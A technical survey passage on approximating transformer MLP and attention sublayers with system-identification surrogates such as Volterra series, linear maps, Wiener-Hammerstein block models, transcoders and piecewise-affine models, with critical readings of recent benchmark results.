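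Their experiments compare against the polynomial method of *EUGens* (2026), which estimates polynomial activation functions with random projections of this kind. Sehanobish and colleagues tested each type of surrogate by substituting it for the last eight MLPs of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and retraining the result to imitate the original. Each type needed the same amount of compute to run. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

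| Test | Original model | Rational | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.0 | 71.9 | 65.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.3 | 51.1 | 35.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 67.5 | 58.1 | 46.3 |

The rational version does better on every test, by a wide margin on the hard ones. The gap is smaller when only four MLPs are replaced, at 72.7 against 72.0 on MMLU and 55.6 against 49.8 on GPQA. Sehanobish and colleagues describe the compressed model as near parity with the original, which fits the first two rows of the table but is too generous for the last two.

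These results are indirect evidence about the shape of an MLP's function. During retraining, the surrogates can learn a different function from the one they replaced, and the scores depend on both the quality of the approximation and the noise from the random projections. A direct comparison would fit a quadratic and a rational function to the same trained MLP, using the same recorded activations, and report the R² of each.

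## Attention as a nonlinear system with memory

An attention sublayer uses vectors from earlier positions, so its Volterra series has lags that an MLP's series lacks. A head is linear if its attention weights are frozen, and a third-degree polynomial if the softmax is removed instead. With the softmax and without frozen weights, its series has infinitely many terms and doesn't converge for a head that concentrates on one token.

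### One head, read three ways

The value and output matrices always act one after the other, so they can merge into a single matrix M = W_O·W_V. The query and key matrices also matter only through their product, W = W_Kᵀ·W_Q/√d_k. The score between the current token i and an earlier token j is then s_ij = x_jᵀ·W·x_i, and the head is

head_i = Σ_j a_ij·M·x_j, with a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

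If we record a head's attention weights a_ij for one passage and treat them as constants, as Golden does for whole models, the head becomes a linear filter that multiplies each token by a fixed matrix, a_ij·M, and adds up the results. This gives each token's exact contribution to the output, but the filter, like Golden's matrices, applies only to that passage.

Now remove the softmax and use the scores themselves as weights:

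head_i = Σ_j (x_jᵀ·W·x_i)·M·x_j

Every term multiplies three token entries. One comes from the current token, through the score, and two come from the attended token, through the score and the value. The head is therefore of first degree in the current token and second degree in the attended one, and doubling all the tokens multiplies the output by eight. Models without the softmax exist, under the confusing name of linear attention. (The name refers to their computing cost, which grows linearly with the length of the text.)

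The head's formula is a very special cubic. A general third-order Volterra model of small GPT-2's attention, with 1,024 tokens of 768 numbers each, would need about 81 quadrillion cubic coefficients per output. In the head's formula, a coefficient can be nonzero only if one of its three factors comes from the current token and the other two come from a single token. The head's four matrices contain just 196,608 weights. Knowing the formula therefore turns an impossible fitting problem into a small one.

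### The series for small scores

With the softmax back in place, the head is no longer a polynomial, but it has a simple expansion when the scores are nearly equal. Let n be the number of tokens that the head can use, and write u_j for the score of token j minus the average score. Subtracting the average from every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Expanding the exponentials gives

exp(u_j) = 1 + u_j + u_j²/2 + …

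The u_j average to zero, so the average of these exponentials is 1 + mean(u²)/2 + …, and dividing by it gives the weights:

a_j = (1/n)·[1 + u_j + ½(u_j² − mean(u²)) + …]

Multiplying each weight by the value v_j = M·x_j and summing over the tokens gives

head = mean(v) + Cov(u, v) + ½·Cov(u², v) + …

where the means and covariances run over the n tokens. The first term is the plain average of the values. The second adds a correction towards the values of tokens with above-average scores.

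This average gives near and distant tokens the same weight, 1/n, which shrinks as the text grows. In engineering, a Volterra model's coefficients usually stay constant over time.

Scores are quadratic in the tokens and values are linear, so the three terms above have degrees one, three and five, and the series continues through the odd degrees. The even degrees are missing because negating every token leaves the scores unchanged but negates the values, and therefore the output. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*. They run a transformer with one attention head followed by a ReLU MLP without biases on a sequence and on its negative, then subtract the two outputs. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the MLP's nonlinearity cancels, leaving only the attention output multiplied by a fixed matrix.

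Biases reintroduce even-order terms. GPT-2 adds a bias to its queries, which puts a first-degree term into each score, and multiplying that term by a value gives a second-degree term. A bias on the values adds only a constant to the output, because the attention weights sum to one.

The first-order term of this series differs from the best linear approximation. The higher odd-order terms correlate with the input, as z³ correlates with z, so they contribute to a linear map fitted to real data.

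### Where the expansion breaks down

Many useful heads concentrate on one token. Suppose a head puts 99% of its weight on one token out of 100 and divides the rest equally among the other 99. The favoured token has 9,801 times the weight of each of the others, so its score must be higher by ln 9,801, or about 9.2. The table shows the weight the truncated series gives this token.

| Highest power of the scores | Degree in the tokens | Weight on the favoured token |
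|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 51% |
| 3 | 7 | 172% |
| 4 | 9 | 426% |
| exact softmax | – | 99% |

The cubic model misses almost all of the concentration. Models above the fifth degree give impossible weights, and adding more terms makes the error worse. If g is the gap in score, the exact weight is e^g/(e^g + 99). This formula becomes infinite at the complex number g = ln 99 + iπ, and a Taylor series around zero cannot converge farther from zero than the nearest such point. The limit here is a gap of about 5.6, at which the favoured token has 73% of the weight. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) locates the corresponding points for three tokens as part of a proof that different heads cannot cancel one another.

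A polynomial fitted by least squares over a limited range of scores avoids this limit, but the weight is still hard to fit because it climbs from 10% to 90% as the gap grows from 2.4 to 6.8 and is nearly flat on both sides. A low-degree polynomial can fit a head that averages broadly over the text, but will probably fit a sharply focused one badly.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem because it cancels changes of scale. Doubling every residual-stream vector leaves the attention output almost unchanged, and the only polynomials with that property are constants. The cubic and the series above therefore describe attention as a function of the normalised vectors, and no polynomial behaves correctly over the whole residual stream. Choosing passages with small residual vectors does not make the scores small either, because normalisation rescales all the vectors to about the same length.

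Expansions of whole models have a related limit. In *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrite a transformer as a sum of Taylor-type polynomials around points the user chooses, plus a remainder. They note that, because of this choice, the remainder generally does not vanish as the degree rises. It was often small in their experiments, but they recommend the method for interpreting a model's computation rather than for approximating it.

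### Fixed lags and moving weights

Engineers have a standard linear model for systems with memory, and attention closely resembles it. Time-delayed dynamic mode decomposition predicts the next state of a system from its last n states:

w_n ≈ A_{n−1}·w_{n−1} + … + A_0·w_0

Each lag has its own matrix, and the matrices stay fixed after least squares has determined them. Alcalde, Widhalm and Yılmaz (2026), in *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics*, present a one-layer, one-head transformer as a nonlinear extension of this model. In their version a small feedforward network first transforms each past state into a vector z_k. Attention then predicts the change from the last state:

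w_n ≈ w_{n−1} + Σ_k α_k·V·z_k

All lags share one matrix V, and the weights α_k depend on the states. The number of parameters therefore does not grow with the length of the memory, while the linear model needs another matrix for every lag. The model has no normalisation layers.

The transformer was about as accurate as the linear model on nearly linear systems, such as an aircraft wing section in a gust, and much more accurate on chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations. The feedforward network is also nonlinear and could account for much of the gain, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention.

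The word "extension" also needs care. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a single head cannot give one lag a positive coefficient and another a negative one. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, show that this restriction makes a lone attention head smooth its predictions too much when the system needs coefficients of both signs. A steady oscillation is a simple example. It follows the rule

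x_{t+1} = 2cos(ω)·x_t − x_{t−1}

where ω is the angle by which it advances at each step. The coefficient of x_{t−1} is −1, and for a slow oscillation the coefficient of x_t is close to +2. No weighted average of the two past values can do this. Alcalde and colleagues' network has a way round the problem, because it receives the time index of each state and can treat the lags differently. A language model can also combine several heads whose value matrices have opposite signs.

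For nonlinear systems, Duthé and colleagues found a different role for attention. When they gave the model an oscillator's position but not its velocity, attention combined past positions into a substitute for the full state, and the MLP after it computed the next step. Engineers build such substitutes by hand and call them delay embeddings. The evidence comes from small models trained on physical signals, so the analogy with language models is tentative.

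A linear model with fixed lags can reproduce a language model's attention head if the head's focus depends on position, but not if it depends on content. A head that always attends to the previous token is exactly linear with one lag. Suppose another head also copies one value, but uses content to choose which of n tokens gets all its weight. If it chooses each token equally often, and the tokens' values are independent of one another and of the choice, the best linear model gives every token a coefficient of 1/n. That model explains only 1/n of the variance, which is 1% for 100 tokens.

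### What a map from one position to itself can capture

The simplest surrogate for attention has no memory and predicts the output at each position from only the input at that position. It can reproduce the average output and the part that comes from the token's own value. It can also use any information about the context that earlier layers have written into that input. If a head puts most of its weight on the first token of every passage, its output hardly changes, so a constant approximates it well.

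The map can't supply information that only the other tokens carry. Suppose a head, on reaching a name for the second time, looks up the word that followed it the first time. The current vector x_i may be almost the same in two passages where that word differs. The map must then give almost the same output in both, and least squares makes that output an average. A more flexible map would not help, because the prediction from x_i alone with the lowest mean squared error, linear or not, is the average output given x_i.

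A sublayer has no measurement noise, but the rest of the text acts as noise for this surrogate. A low R² may therefore come from missing memory or missing nonlinearity. Adding lagged inputs to the linear map would help to separate the two. If R² rises, the surrogate lacked memory, although R² could still be low for a content-based head even with every lag included.

### Neural Block Linearization

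In *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025) tested maps of this kind on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, much larger than those in the studies of single MLPs. They ran 256 samples of web text through each model, computed the best position-by-position linear approximation of every attention sublayer, and replaced the sublayers that looked easiest to approximate. They kept the residual connection, and the method needs no retraining.

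To choose the sublayers, they use canonical correlation analysis. This finds the direction in the input and the direction in the output whose projections correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on. If the correlations are ρ_1, ρ_2, … and the input and output have the same width, the error of the linear map satisfies

1 − R² ≤ Σ_i (1 − ρ_i²)

The proof contains a more informative formula, in which 1 − R² is the sum of the terms (1 − ρ_i²), each weighted by the share of output variance along its direction. These weights add up to one, but the bound replaces each with one. If all the correlations were 0.9 in a model of width 4,096, the true error would be 0.19 and the bound would be 778. The bound is therefore useful only for ranking sublayers, and the ranking counts directions with almost no variance as heavily as those with the most.

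A more serious weakness of the ranking is that Erdogan and colleagues fit the map to the attention output alone but compute the correlations for the attention output plus the residual stream. Suppose the attention output had 1% of the input's variance and was unrelated to the input. The linear map would explain none of the attention output, yet the input and the sum would have a correlation of 0.995. The method therefore tends to favour sublayers that add little to the stream, whether or not they are close to linear.

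In Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the 16 top-ranked sublayers are the 16 in the upper half of the model. An earlier method chooses attention sublayers for deletion with a simpler criterion based on cosine distance, which picks the same 16 in Mistral. Erdogan and colleagues report that their criterion works better for Llama at this level, with an average score of 62.5 against 58.0. But the eight test scores they list for the cosine criterion also average 62.5.

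The next table gives average scores on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, most of them multiple choice. "Deleted" means that the same number of attention sublayers were removed. The last column gives text generation speed with the linear maps, relative to the original model.

| Model | Sublayers replaced | Original | Linear maps | Deleted | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 1.20× |
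| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 1.37× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 1.17× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 67.9 | 1.25× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 70.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 1.37× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 of 32 | 63.6 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 1.32× |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 32 of 80 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 1.24× |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 54 of 80 | 76.0 | 65.4 | 48.3 | 1.44× |

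This is a good result for speeding up a model. Replaced sublayers also need no stored keys and values, so replacing 12 of 32 shrinks the key-value cache by 37.5%. The abstract reports a loss of "less than 1%" for the DeepSeek model, but the drop from 63.6 to 62.4 is 1.2 points, or almost 2% of the original score.

The result is much weaker evidence that attention is nearly linear. Deleting eight sublayers works about as well as replacing them with linear maps, so those sublayers hardly matter for these tests. The maps are clearly better than deletion only when 12 or more sublayers are replaced, and accuracy is already falling by then. They do capture something at that stage, since accuracy is 17 points higher with the maps than with deletion when 54 sublayers are removed from the 70-billion-parameter model. But the tests use mostly short questions, and finding a detail in a long document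 would be a harder test for a map that has no access to earlier tokens.

Fine-tuning the maps did little to close the gap. With 16 sublayers replaced in the DeepSeek model, it raised the average from 56.8 to 58.2, still far below 63.6. Such a small gain would be expected if the maps mainly lack information from other tokens, but the fine-tuning was light and a longer run might have recovered more.

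How well the maps work also depends heavily on the text used to fit them. Erdogan and colleagues replaced eight sublayers of Llama-3.1-8B with linear maps and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. It was 7.18 with maps fitted to Wikipedia and 9.57 with maps fitted to general web text. Deleting eight sublayers chosen with the same web text gave 7.48, so the web-fitted maps did worse than deletion. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern, with 5.59 and 7.33 for the maps and 6.81 for deletion. Whipp's affine maps for MLPs held up fairly well across English texts, but those maps received the sublayer's whole input. A map that receives only one position relies on how that position usually relates to its context, and this relation may vary more between kinds of text.

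### Recovering attention from chosen inputs

A researcher who can choose the inputs and knows the form of the softmax doesn't need to approximate attention. Bhattamishra and colleagues give a short procedure for a head whose output is a single number, with a vector v in place of the matrix M.

With only one token in the sequence, its attention weight must be 1. The output is then x·v, and d such probes determine v. Next comes a sequence of two tokens, a + b followed by b. Their scores differ by aᵀ·W·b, so the output is

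y = b·v + σ(aᵀ·W·b)·(a·v)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function. Everything except W is now known. Solving for the sigmoid and inverting it gives the number aᵀ·W·b, which is a linear equation in the entries of W. After enough such probes, ordinary linear algebra recovers the whole matrix. The infinite series is no obstacle here, because a logarithm undoes the softmax exactly.

For a width of 768, the procedure takes 768 + 768² = 590,592 probes. If the head size r is much smaller than the width d, W has low rank, and a number of probes proportional to dr is enough. The procedure also tolerates small output errors if the researcher scales the probes to keep the score difference between −½ and ½. The attention weights then lie between 38% and 62%, where the inverse of the sigmoid is not too steep.

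Several heads are harder, because the researcher observes only their sum. Heads with the same W are impossible to tell apart, since they always produce the same weights and only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim separate the remaining heads with a neat trick. They place one altered token in front of m copies of another token q. Relative to the output for q alone, the output changes by

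Σ_h c_h·r_h / (m + r_h)

where r_h is the exponential of head h's score difference and c_h is the corresponding difference in value. This is a ratio of two polynomials in m, and its values for 2H different m determine all the r_h and c_h of H heads. The full method needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 probes, or about 28 million for one attention sublayer of small GPT-2.

The method is also extremely sensitive to rounding. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in every test. When they rounded the outputs to double precision, about 16 digits, and tested models of width 3, the method succeeded in 99 of 100 runs with two heads, one of 100 with four, and none with eight. Language models usually run at much lower precision than double.

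*Finite Probes Suffice* (September 2026) gives the smallest probe count. For layers with h heads, d(2h + 1) + 1 probes are enough, and a single head needs only d + 1. Small GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, which gives 19,201 probes of at most 65 tokens each. Fewer probes are needed because the researcher observes more from each one, recording every layer's full output vector at every position. The guarantee holds only for stacks of pure attention layers, and only for almost every setting of their weights.

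A head recovered exactly in this way is also correct on real text, unlike an approximate surrogate fitted to artificial inputs. But the three proofs use a formula with no position encoding. In Llama models, the score between two tokens depends on their distance, so the copies of q in Kim and Kim's probes would no longer have equal scores. Normalisation is easier to handle in a single sublayer, because a hook can insert the chosen vectors after the normalisation step. However, anyone who can insert vectors into an open model can also read its weights directly. The methods would be most useful for models with hidden weights, but the proofs require arbitrary vectors as inputs, and users of those models can normally submit only text.

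## Block-oriented surrogates

A full polynomial surrogate is large because it has a separate coefficient for every product of inputs. Block-oriented models are much smaller because they contain only linear maps and nonlinear functions of a single variable. An ordinary MLP is already a block-oriented model, with thousands of these functions. Nobody knows whether a model with far fewer of them could reproduce the MLP's outputs on real text.

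### Two kinds of block in different orders

Let u be an input signal, G and S linear filters, and f and g curves that act on each value separately. Engineers name the models by the order of the blocks:

| Model | Formula | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Hammerstein | y = S[f(u)] | a nonlinear actuator that drives a linear process |
| Wiener | y = g(G[u]) | a linear process with a nonlinear sensor |
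| Wiener-Hammerstein | y = S[f(G[u])] | a diode circuit between two filters |
| Hammerstein-Wiener | y = g(G[f(u)]) | a radio-frequency power amplifier |

The last two names are easy to confuse, and *Bias Control and Linearization of the Transfer Function* (2024) treats them as one model.

The best linear approximation helps distinguish these models. Schoukens and Tiels explain that for a Hammerstein model with Gaussian input, it equals S times a gain. The gain changes with the strength and offset of the input but not with its frequency content, because the input reaches the curve unfiltered. For a Wiener model, the approximation is G times a gain that does depend on the input's frequency content, because G determines how much of each frequency reaches the curve.

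For a Wiener-Hammerstein model, the approximation is proportional to the product of G and S, so a linear fit can't show which dynamics come before the curve and which come after. One method tries every way of dividing the poles and zeros (the numbers that define a filter) between G and S. With 12 poles and zeros, this can take 4,096 fits. In a Hammerstein-Wiener model, the first curve makes the internal signal non-Gaussian, so the approximation is only roughly proportional to G. The proportionality becomes exact for very weak inputs, because both curves then act as straight lines.

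Parallel models add up several branches:

- parallel Hammerstein: y = Σ_k S_k[f_k(u)]
- parallel Wiener: y = Σ_k g_k(G_k[u])
- parallel Wiener-Hammerstein: y = Σ_k S_k[f_k(G_k[u])]

A parallel Hammerstein model can't contain a product of inputs from two different times, however many branches it has. Parallel Wiener and Wiener-Hammerstein models can approximate a very wide class of systems with memory.

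Schoukens, in *Block-oriented data-driven modeling starting from the best linear approximation*, gives a test for parallel branches, which is to repeat the linear fit at several operating points. In a Hammerstein, Wiener or Wiener-Hammerstein model with one branch, only the overall gain changes. With several branches, the gains change by different amounts, so the zeros of the combined filter move while its poles stay fixed. (Moving poles are a sign of feedback.)

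### One branch per neuron

A linear filter without memory is just a matrix. Write w_k for the input weights of neuron k, o_k for its output weights and b_k for its bias. The MLP formula then becomes

MLP(x) = b_out + Σ_k o_k·φ(w_k·x + b_k)

Each term in an MLP's output is a linear map followed by a nonlinear function and another linear map. An MLP is therefore a memoryless parallel Wiener-Hammerstein model, with 3,072 branches in GPT-2 small.

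The simpler models, Hammerstein and Wiener, would be poor surrogates. A memoryless Hammerstein model applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of x separately, so it contains no products of coordinates. In a memoryless Wiener model, each output coordinate is a nonlinear function of a single weighted sum of the coordinates of x.

Gated MLPs don't quite fit the pattern, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a strongly active gated neuron is approximately bilinear. The paper splits such a neuron into two features according to the sign of its output, one for the sum of its two weight vectors and one for their difference.

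An ordinary MLP is a parallel Wiener-Hammerstein model by construction, so showing that such a model fits it is uninformative. The useful measurement is the smallest number of branches that fits the MLP when each branch can have its own curve. One branch can then replace several neurons. For example, two ReLU neurons with the same input and output weights but different biases are equivalent to one branch whose curve has two bends.

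For GPT-2 small, a branch with a cubic curve has 768 input weights, 768 output weights and three coefficients, so about 384 branches have as many parameters as an affine surrogate. The nearest existing evidence is Whipp's two-layer network with 768 GELU neurons, a model of this type with a fixed curve. It recovered only 12% of the variance that the linear map missed. Fitting the curves or training for longer might improve on this.

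### The branches inside a polynomial

Suppose that every branch has a polynomial curve, g_k(t) = c_k1·t + c_k2·t² + c_k3·t³ + …. The third-degree part of the model is then

Σ_k c_k3·o_k·(w_k·x)³

Expanding the cube gives the coefficient of x_i·x_j·x_l in output a:

T₃(a, i, j, l) = Σ_k c_k3·o_k(a)·w_k(i)·w_k(j)·w_k(l)

The third-order Volterra kernel T₃ is a tensor, an array with more than two indices. Branch k contributes the outer product of its output weights o_k with three copies of its input weights w_k, scaled by the coefficient c_k3. At order s, the product has s copies of w_k and the coefficient is c_ks, while o_k and w_k stay the same.

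Recovering the branches therefore means writing the kernels as a sum of such simple terms. The shortest possible sum is called the canonical polyadic decomposition. *Decoupling multivariate polynomials* (Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva, 2017) decomposes the kernels of all orders together, with shared weights, and recovers the branches of a small test system.

This isn't practical for a language model, where the cubic kernel of a single MLP has billions of coefficients.

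### Recovering branches from Jacobians

Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens (2014), in *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information*, avoid the large kernels by using slopes. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the block model at the point x is

J(x) = Σ_k g_k′(w_k·x)·o_k·w_kᵀ

Moving to another point changes only the slopes g_k′ and leaves the vectors o_k and w_k alone. Jacobians from many points therefore share the same building blocks, and together they form a tensor with three indices, whatever the degree of the curves. The method has six steps:

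1. Compute the Jacobian at N input points.
2. Stack the N matrices into one tensor.
3. Choose a number of branches r and look for vectors o_k, w_k and h_k such that the Jacobian at each point p is close to Σ_k h_k(p)·o_k·w_kᵀ. Try increasing values of r until the error is small enough.
4. Read h_k(p) as the slope of curve k at point p.
5. Reconstruct the curves. Dreesen and colleagues fit their coefficients to recorded outputs by linear least squares. *Weighted tensor decomposition for approximate decoupling of multivariate polynomials* (2016) describes another way, which fits the slopes and then integrates them.
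6. Compare the reconstructed function with the original.

In a worked example with two inputs, two outputs and two branches, Jacobians at two points were enough to recover the weights to machine precision.

A researcher could try this on an MLP in small GPT-2. Jacobians at 3,072 tokens would contain 1.8 billion numbers, a manageable 7 gigabytes or so in single precision. The decomposition is harder, because no direct method finds the right r and the search for the vectors can get stuck in a poor solution. The 2014 method also assumes that an exact decomposition exists, whereas a surrogate with a few hundred branches would only be approximate.

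A decomposition can fit the Jacobians perfectly and still give the wrong branches. For a system with two inputs, two outputs and three branches, Usevich and colleagues decomposed the Jacobians at three points. The result matched them to a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but its weights were not those of the true branches. The ordinary decomposition treats the slopes h_k(p) as free numbers, although they must all come from one curve. Adding this constraint recovered the right branches. The comparison in step 6 should therefore use new inputs, where the wrong branches would fail.

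### What the data leave undetermined

Even ideal data don't determine a block model uniquely. The order of the branches is arbitrary because their outputs are added. Scale can also move between blocks. Doubling w_k changes nothing if the curve becomes twice as wide, and a taller curve can compensate for smaller output weights. A known activation function removes some of this freedom. GELU(2t) is not a multiple of GELU(t), so a GELU branch has a definite input scale, whereas a ReLU branch doesn't. Constants can also move between branches, since only their total effect on the output matters.

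None of this affects what a branch responds to. A more serious ambiguity arises when the curves are quadratic and several branches write to the same output direction. Let p and q be two weighted sums of the input. Then

p² + q² = ((p + q)/√2)² + ((p − q)/√2)²

The left side of the equation has one branch for p and one for q, while the right side has branches for two mixtures of them. Both sides give the same output for every input, as does any other rotation of p and q. The equation fails if fourth powers replace the squares, so higher-order terms can reveal the true branches.

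Usevich and colleagues give the example of the polynomial −8u₁² − 8u₁u₂ − 20u₂². It equals −(−2u₁ + 2u₂)² − (2u₁ + 4u₂)², which uses the input directions of the branches that generated it. An eigenvector decomposition also reproduces the polynomial exactly, but with two different directions that are orthogonal to each other. Eigenvectors of a quadratic surrogate, like those studied by Belrose and Rigg and by Pearce and colleagues, are therefore a convenient description of the function but need not match the network's own branches.

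The problem is relevant to GPT-2 because its activation function, GELU, is close to quadratic when its input is standard normal. Less than 2% of a GELU neuron's variance then comes from terms above second order, and only those terms can distinguish neurons that write to the same output direction.

Different output directions make the branches easier to separate. Kruskal's theorem, which Dreesen and colleagues use, guarantees a unique decomposition for up to 1,534 branches when input and output both have 768 dimensions and the branches' slopes vary independently. Purely quadratic curves lower the limit to 1,151, because their slopes can't all vary independently. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A larger decomposition may still be unique, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

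An accurate fit shows that the recovered branches together compute nearly the right function, but other sets of branches may do equally well, so accuracy alone doesn't establish that a particular branch is a mechanism of the model. The case for a branch is stronger if it appears in all fits from different random starts, matches the sublayer's slopes as well as its outputs, and corresponds to identifiable neurons. A branch that merges 40 neurons can still be a useful summary, but no single component of the network computes it.

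### Transcoders as block models

Researchers have already fitted very large parallel block models, called transcoders, to MLPs. A transcoder computes W₂·σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ sets most of the hidden values to zero. Each hidden value, or feature, is one Wiener-Hammerstein branch. A skip transcoder adds a linear branch, W_skip·x.

Some transcoders become sparse through a penalty on active features during training. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose instead keep only the k largest hidden values for each token. Whether a feature stays active then depends on the other features, so the branches are not fully separate.

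Their transcoders for Pythia-160m had 32,768 features, with 32 or 64 active on each token. The table gives the variance explained and the rise in the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) when the surrogate replaces one MLP. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Layer | Variance, transcoder | Variance, skip transcoder | Loss, transcoder | Loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.9% | +0.2% | +0.0% |
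| 2 | 80.7% | 85.3% | +1.4% | +1.0% |
| 4 | 74.3% | 87.4% | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| 6 | 77.8% | 86.5% | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| 8 | 85.2% | 90.3% | +1.3% | +0.9% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 88.8% | +1.7% | +1.3% |

These surrogates raise perplexity far less than affine maps do. If the loss is around 3.5 nats per token, a 1% rise in loss increases perplexity by about 3.6%. Balogh's affine map for layer 2 of the same model raised perplexity by 118%. The two tests used different text, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

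Keeping the damage low requires a large surrogate. A transcoder with 32,768 features has about 50 million weights, more than ten times as many as the MLP it replaces. It is simpler only in that few branches are active at once.

The linear branch adds just over 1% to the number of weights, yet in layer 4 it raises the variance explained by 13 points. Paulo and colleagues suggest that it helps by removing a limit on rank. With 32 active features, the transcoder's local linear map has a rank of at most 32, while an MLP's can be much higher.

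In Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, skip transcoders explained only 67 to 82% of the variance in the four layers tested but raised the loss by just 0.5% in each.

### Are the recovered branches real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the features in 13 published transcoders match neurons of the original MLPs. They counted a feature as a match if its input and output weights both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching features made up 6% to 37% of all features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of activations.

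The matching features also account for nearly all the agreement in slopes. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP had a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The matching features alone reached the same value, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a few dozen active branches can't reproduce a high-rank matrix, but that limit doesn't explain why the other features contribute so little.

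Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared in the second transcoder, and 7,600 of them matched MLP neurons. With a million features each, only 22,000 reappeared. This is close to 20,480, which is twice the number of MLP neurons, counting each neuron once for each sign.

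In another experiment, they initialized the features to the neurons' input directions. After training, 92% of features still resembled a neuron's input direction, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Two very different sets of branches therefore fit the MLP about equally well, which illustrates the identifiability problem.

The other features may still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its strongest example for 76% of the phrases, compared with close to zero for neurons. They are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts separately, and a feature can be useful to a human reader without being a step in the model's computation.

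Keeping only the most active neurons is a strong alternative. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept roughly the top 50 to 60 for each token and trained one linear map to correct their combined output. This disturbed the model's predictions less than a transcoder did, although it explained much less of the variance. Any new block model with few branches should have to beat this baseline.

### Block structures for attention

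Block-oriented models don't suit attention well, because their linear blocks are fixed while the attention weights of most heads change with the input. A head that attends by content multiplies a value by a weight that depends on other tokens, and a block-oriented model can form such products only indirectly.

Consider a head without the softmax, which sums products of three weighted sums of token entries. Any product pqr can be written with four cubes:

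24pqr = (p + q + r)³ − (p + q − r)³ − (p − q + r)³ − (−p + q + r)³

Each cube is one Wiener-Hammerstein branch. A head of size 64 has 64 × 64 such products for every token it can attend to. At four cubes per product, that makes 16,384 branches per token and nearly 17 million for a passage of 1,024 tokens, while the head itself has only 196,608 weights. A more efficient construction might need fewer branches, but the softmax would add further terms.

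Methods for recovering branches with memory have the same difficulty. *Low-rank tensor recovery for Jacobian-based Volterra identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* (Usevich, Dreesen and Ishteva, 2021) recovers the linear filters before and after each static nonlinearity from Volterra kernels. The method assumes that the same filters apply at every time step, which is not true of an attention head that selects positions by content.

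A more natural surrogate keeps the attention formula and simplifies the heads. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaces attention sublayers with Lorsas, which have many small heads, only a few of them active. Together with transcoders for the MLPs, Lorsas explain more than 60% of the output variance in every layer, with lower values for attention in the middle layers. These figures come from a chess model and may not carry over to language models.

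No published study appears to have fitted a Hammerstein, Wiener or Wiener-Hammerstein model with free curves to a sublayer of a language model. Engineers have tried related methods on other systems. *Retrieving interpretability to support vector machine regression models in dynamic system identification* (Pena-Campos, Patino and colleagues, 2025) splits a black-box model into one contribution per input and tests the method on simulated Wiener and Hammerstein systems. *Synthetic data generation for system identification* (2024) uses a transformer with 5.6 million weights as a surrogate for Wiener-Hammerstein systems, generating training data for a block model with 137 parameters.

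## Switching surrogates: a linear map and a decision

The surrogates described so far apply one formula to every input. A switching surrogate has several simple formulas and a rule that picks one for each input. This can be a good tradeoff between accuracy and complexity if an MLP is nearly linear on most tokens and strongly nonlinear on a few, because only those few need a more complicated formula.

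### Piecewise-affine systems

The standard switching model in engineering is the piecewise-affine system, which divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries and applies a different affine map in each. *Shrinkage Strategies for Structure Selection and Identification of Piecewise Affine Models* (2020) gives an example with three regions. If y and u are the previous output and input, the next output is, apart from noise,

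- −0.4y + u + 1.5 if 4y − u + 10 < 0
- −0.3y + 0.5u − 1.7 if 5y + u − 6 > 0
- 0.5y − u − 0.5 otherwise

In a general switched system, the active map can change for reasons unrelated to the input, as when a driver changes gear. In a piecewise-affine system, as *Real-time Hybrid System Identification with Online Deterministic Annealing* (2024) defines it, the input and the system's state determine the map.

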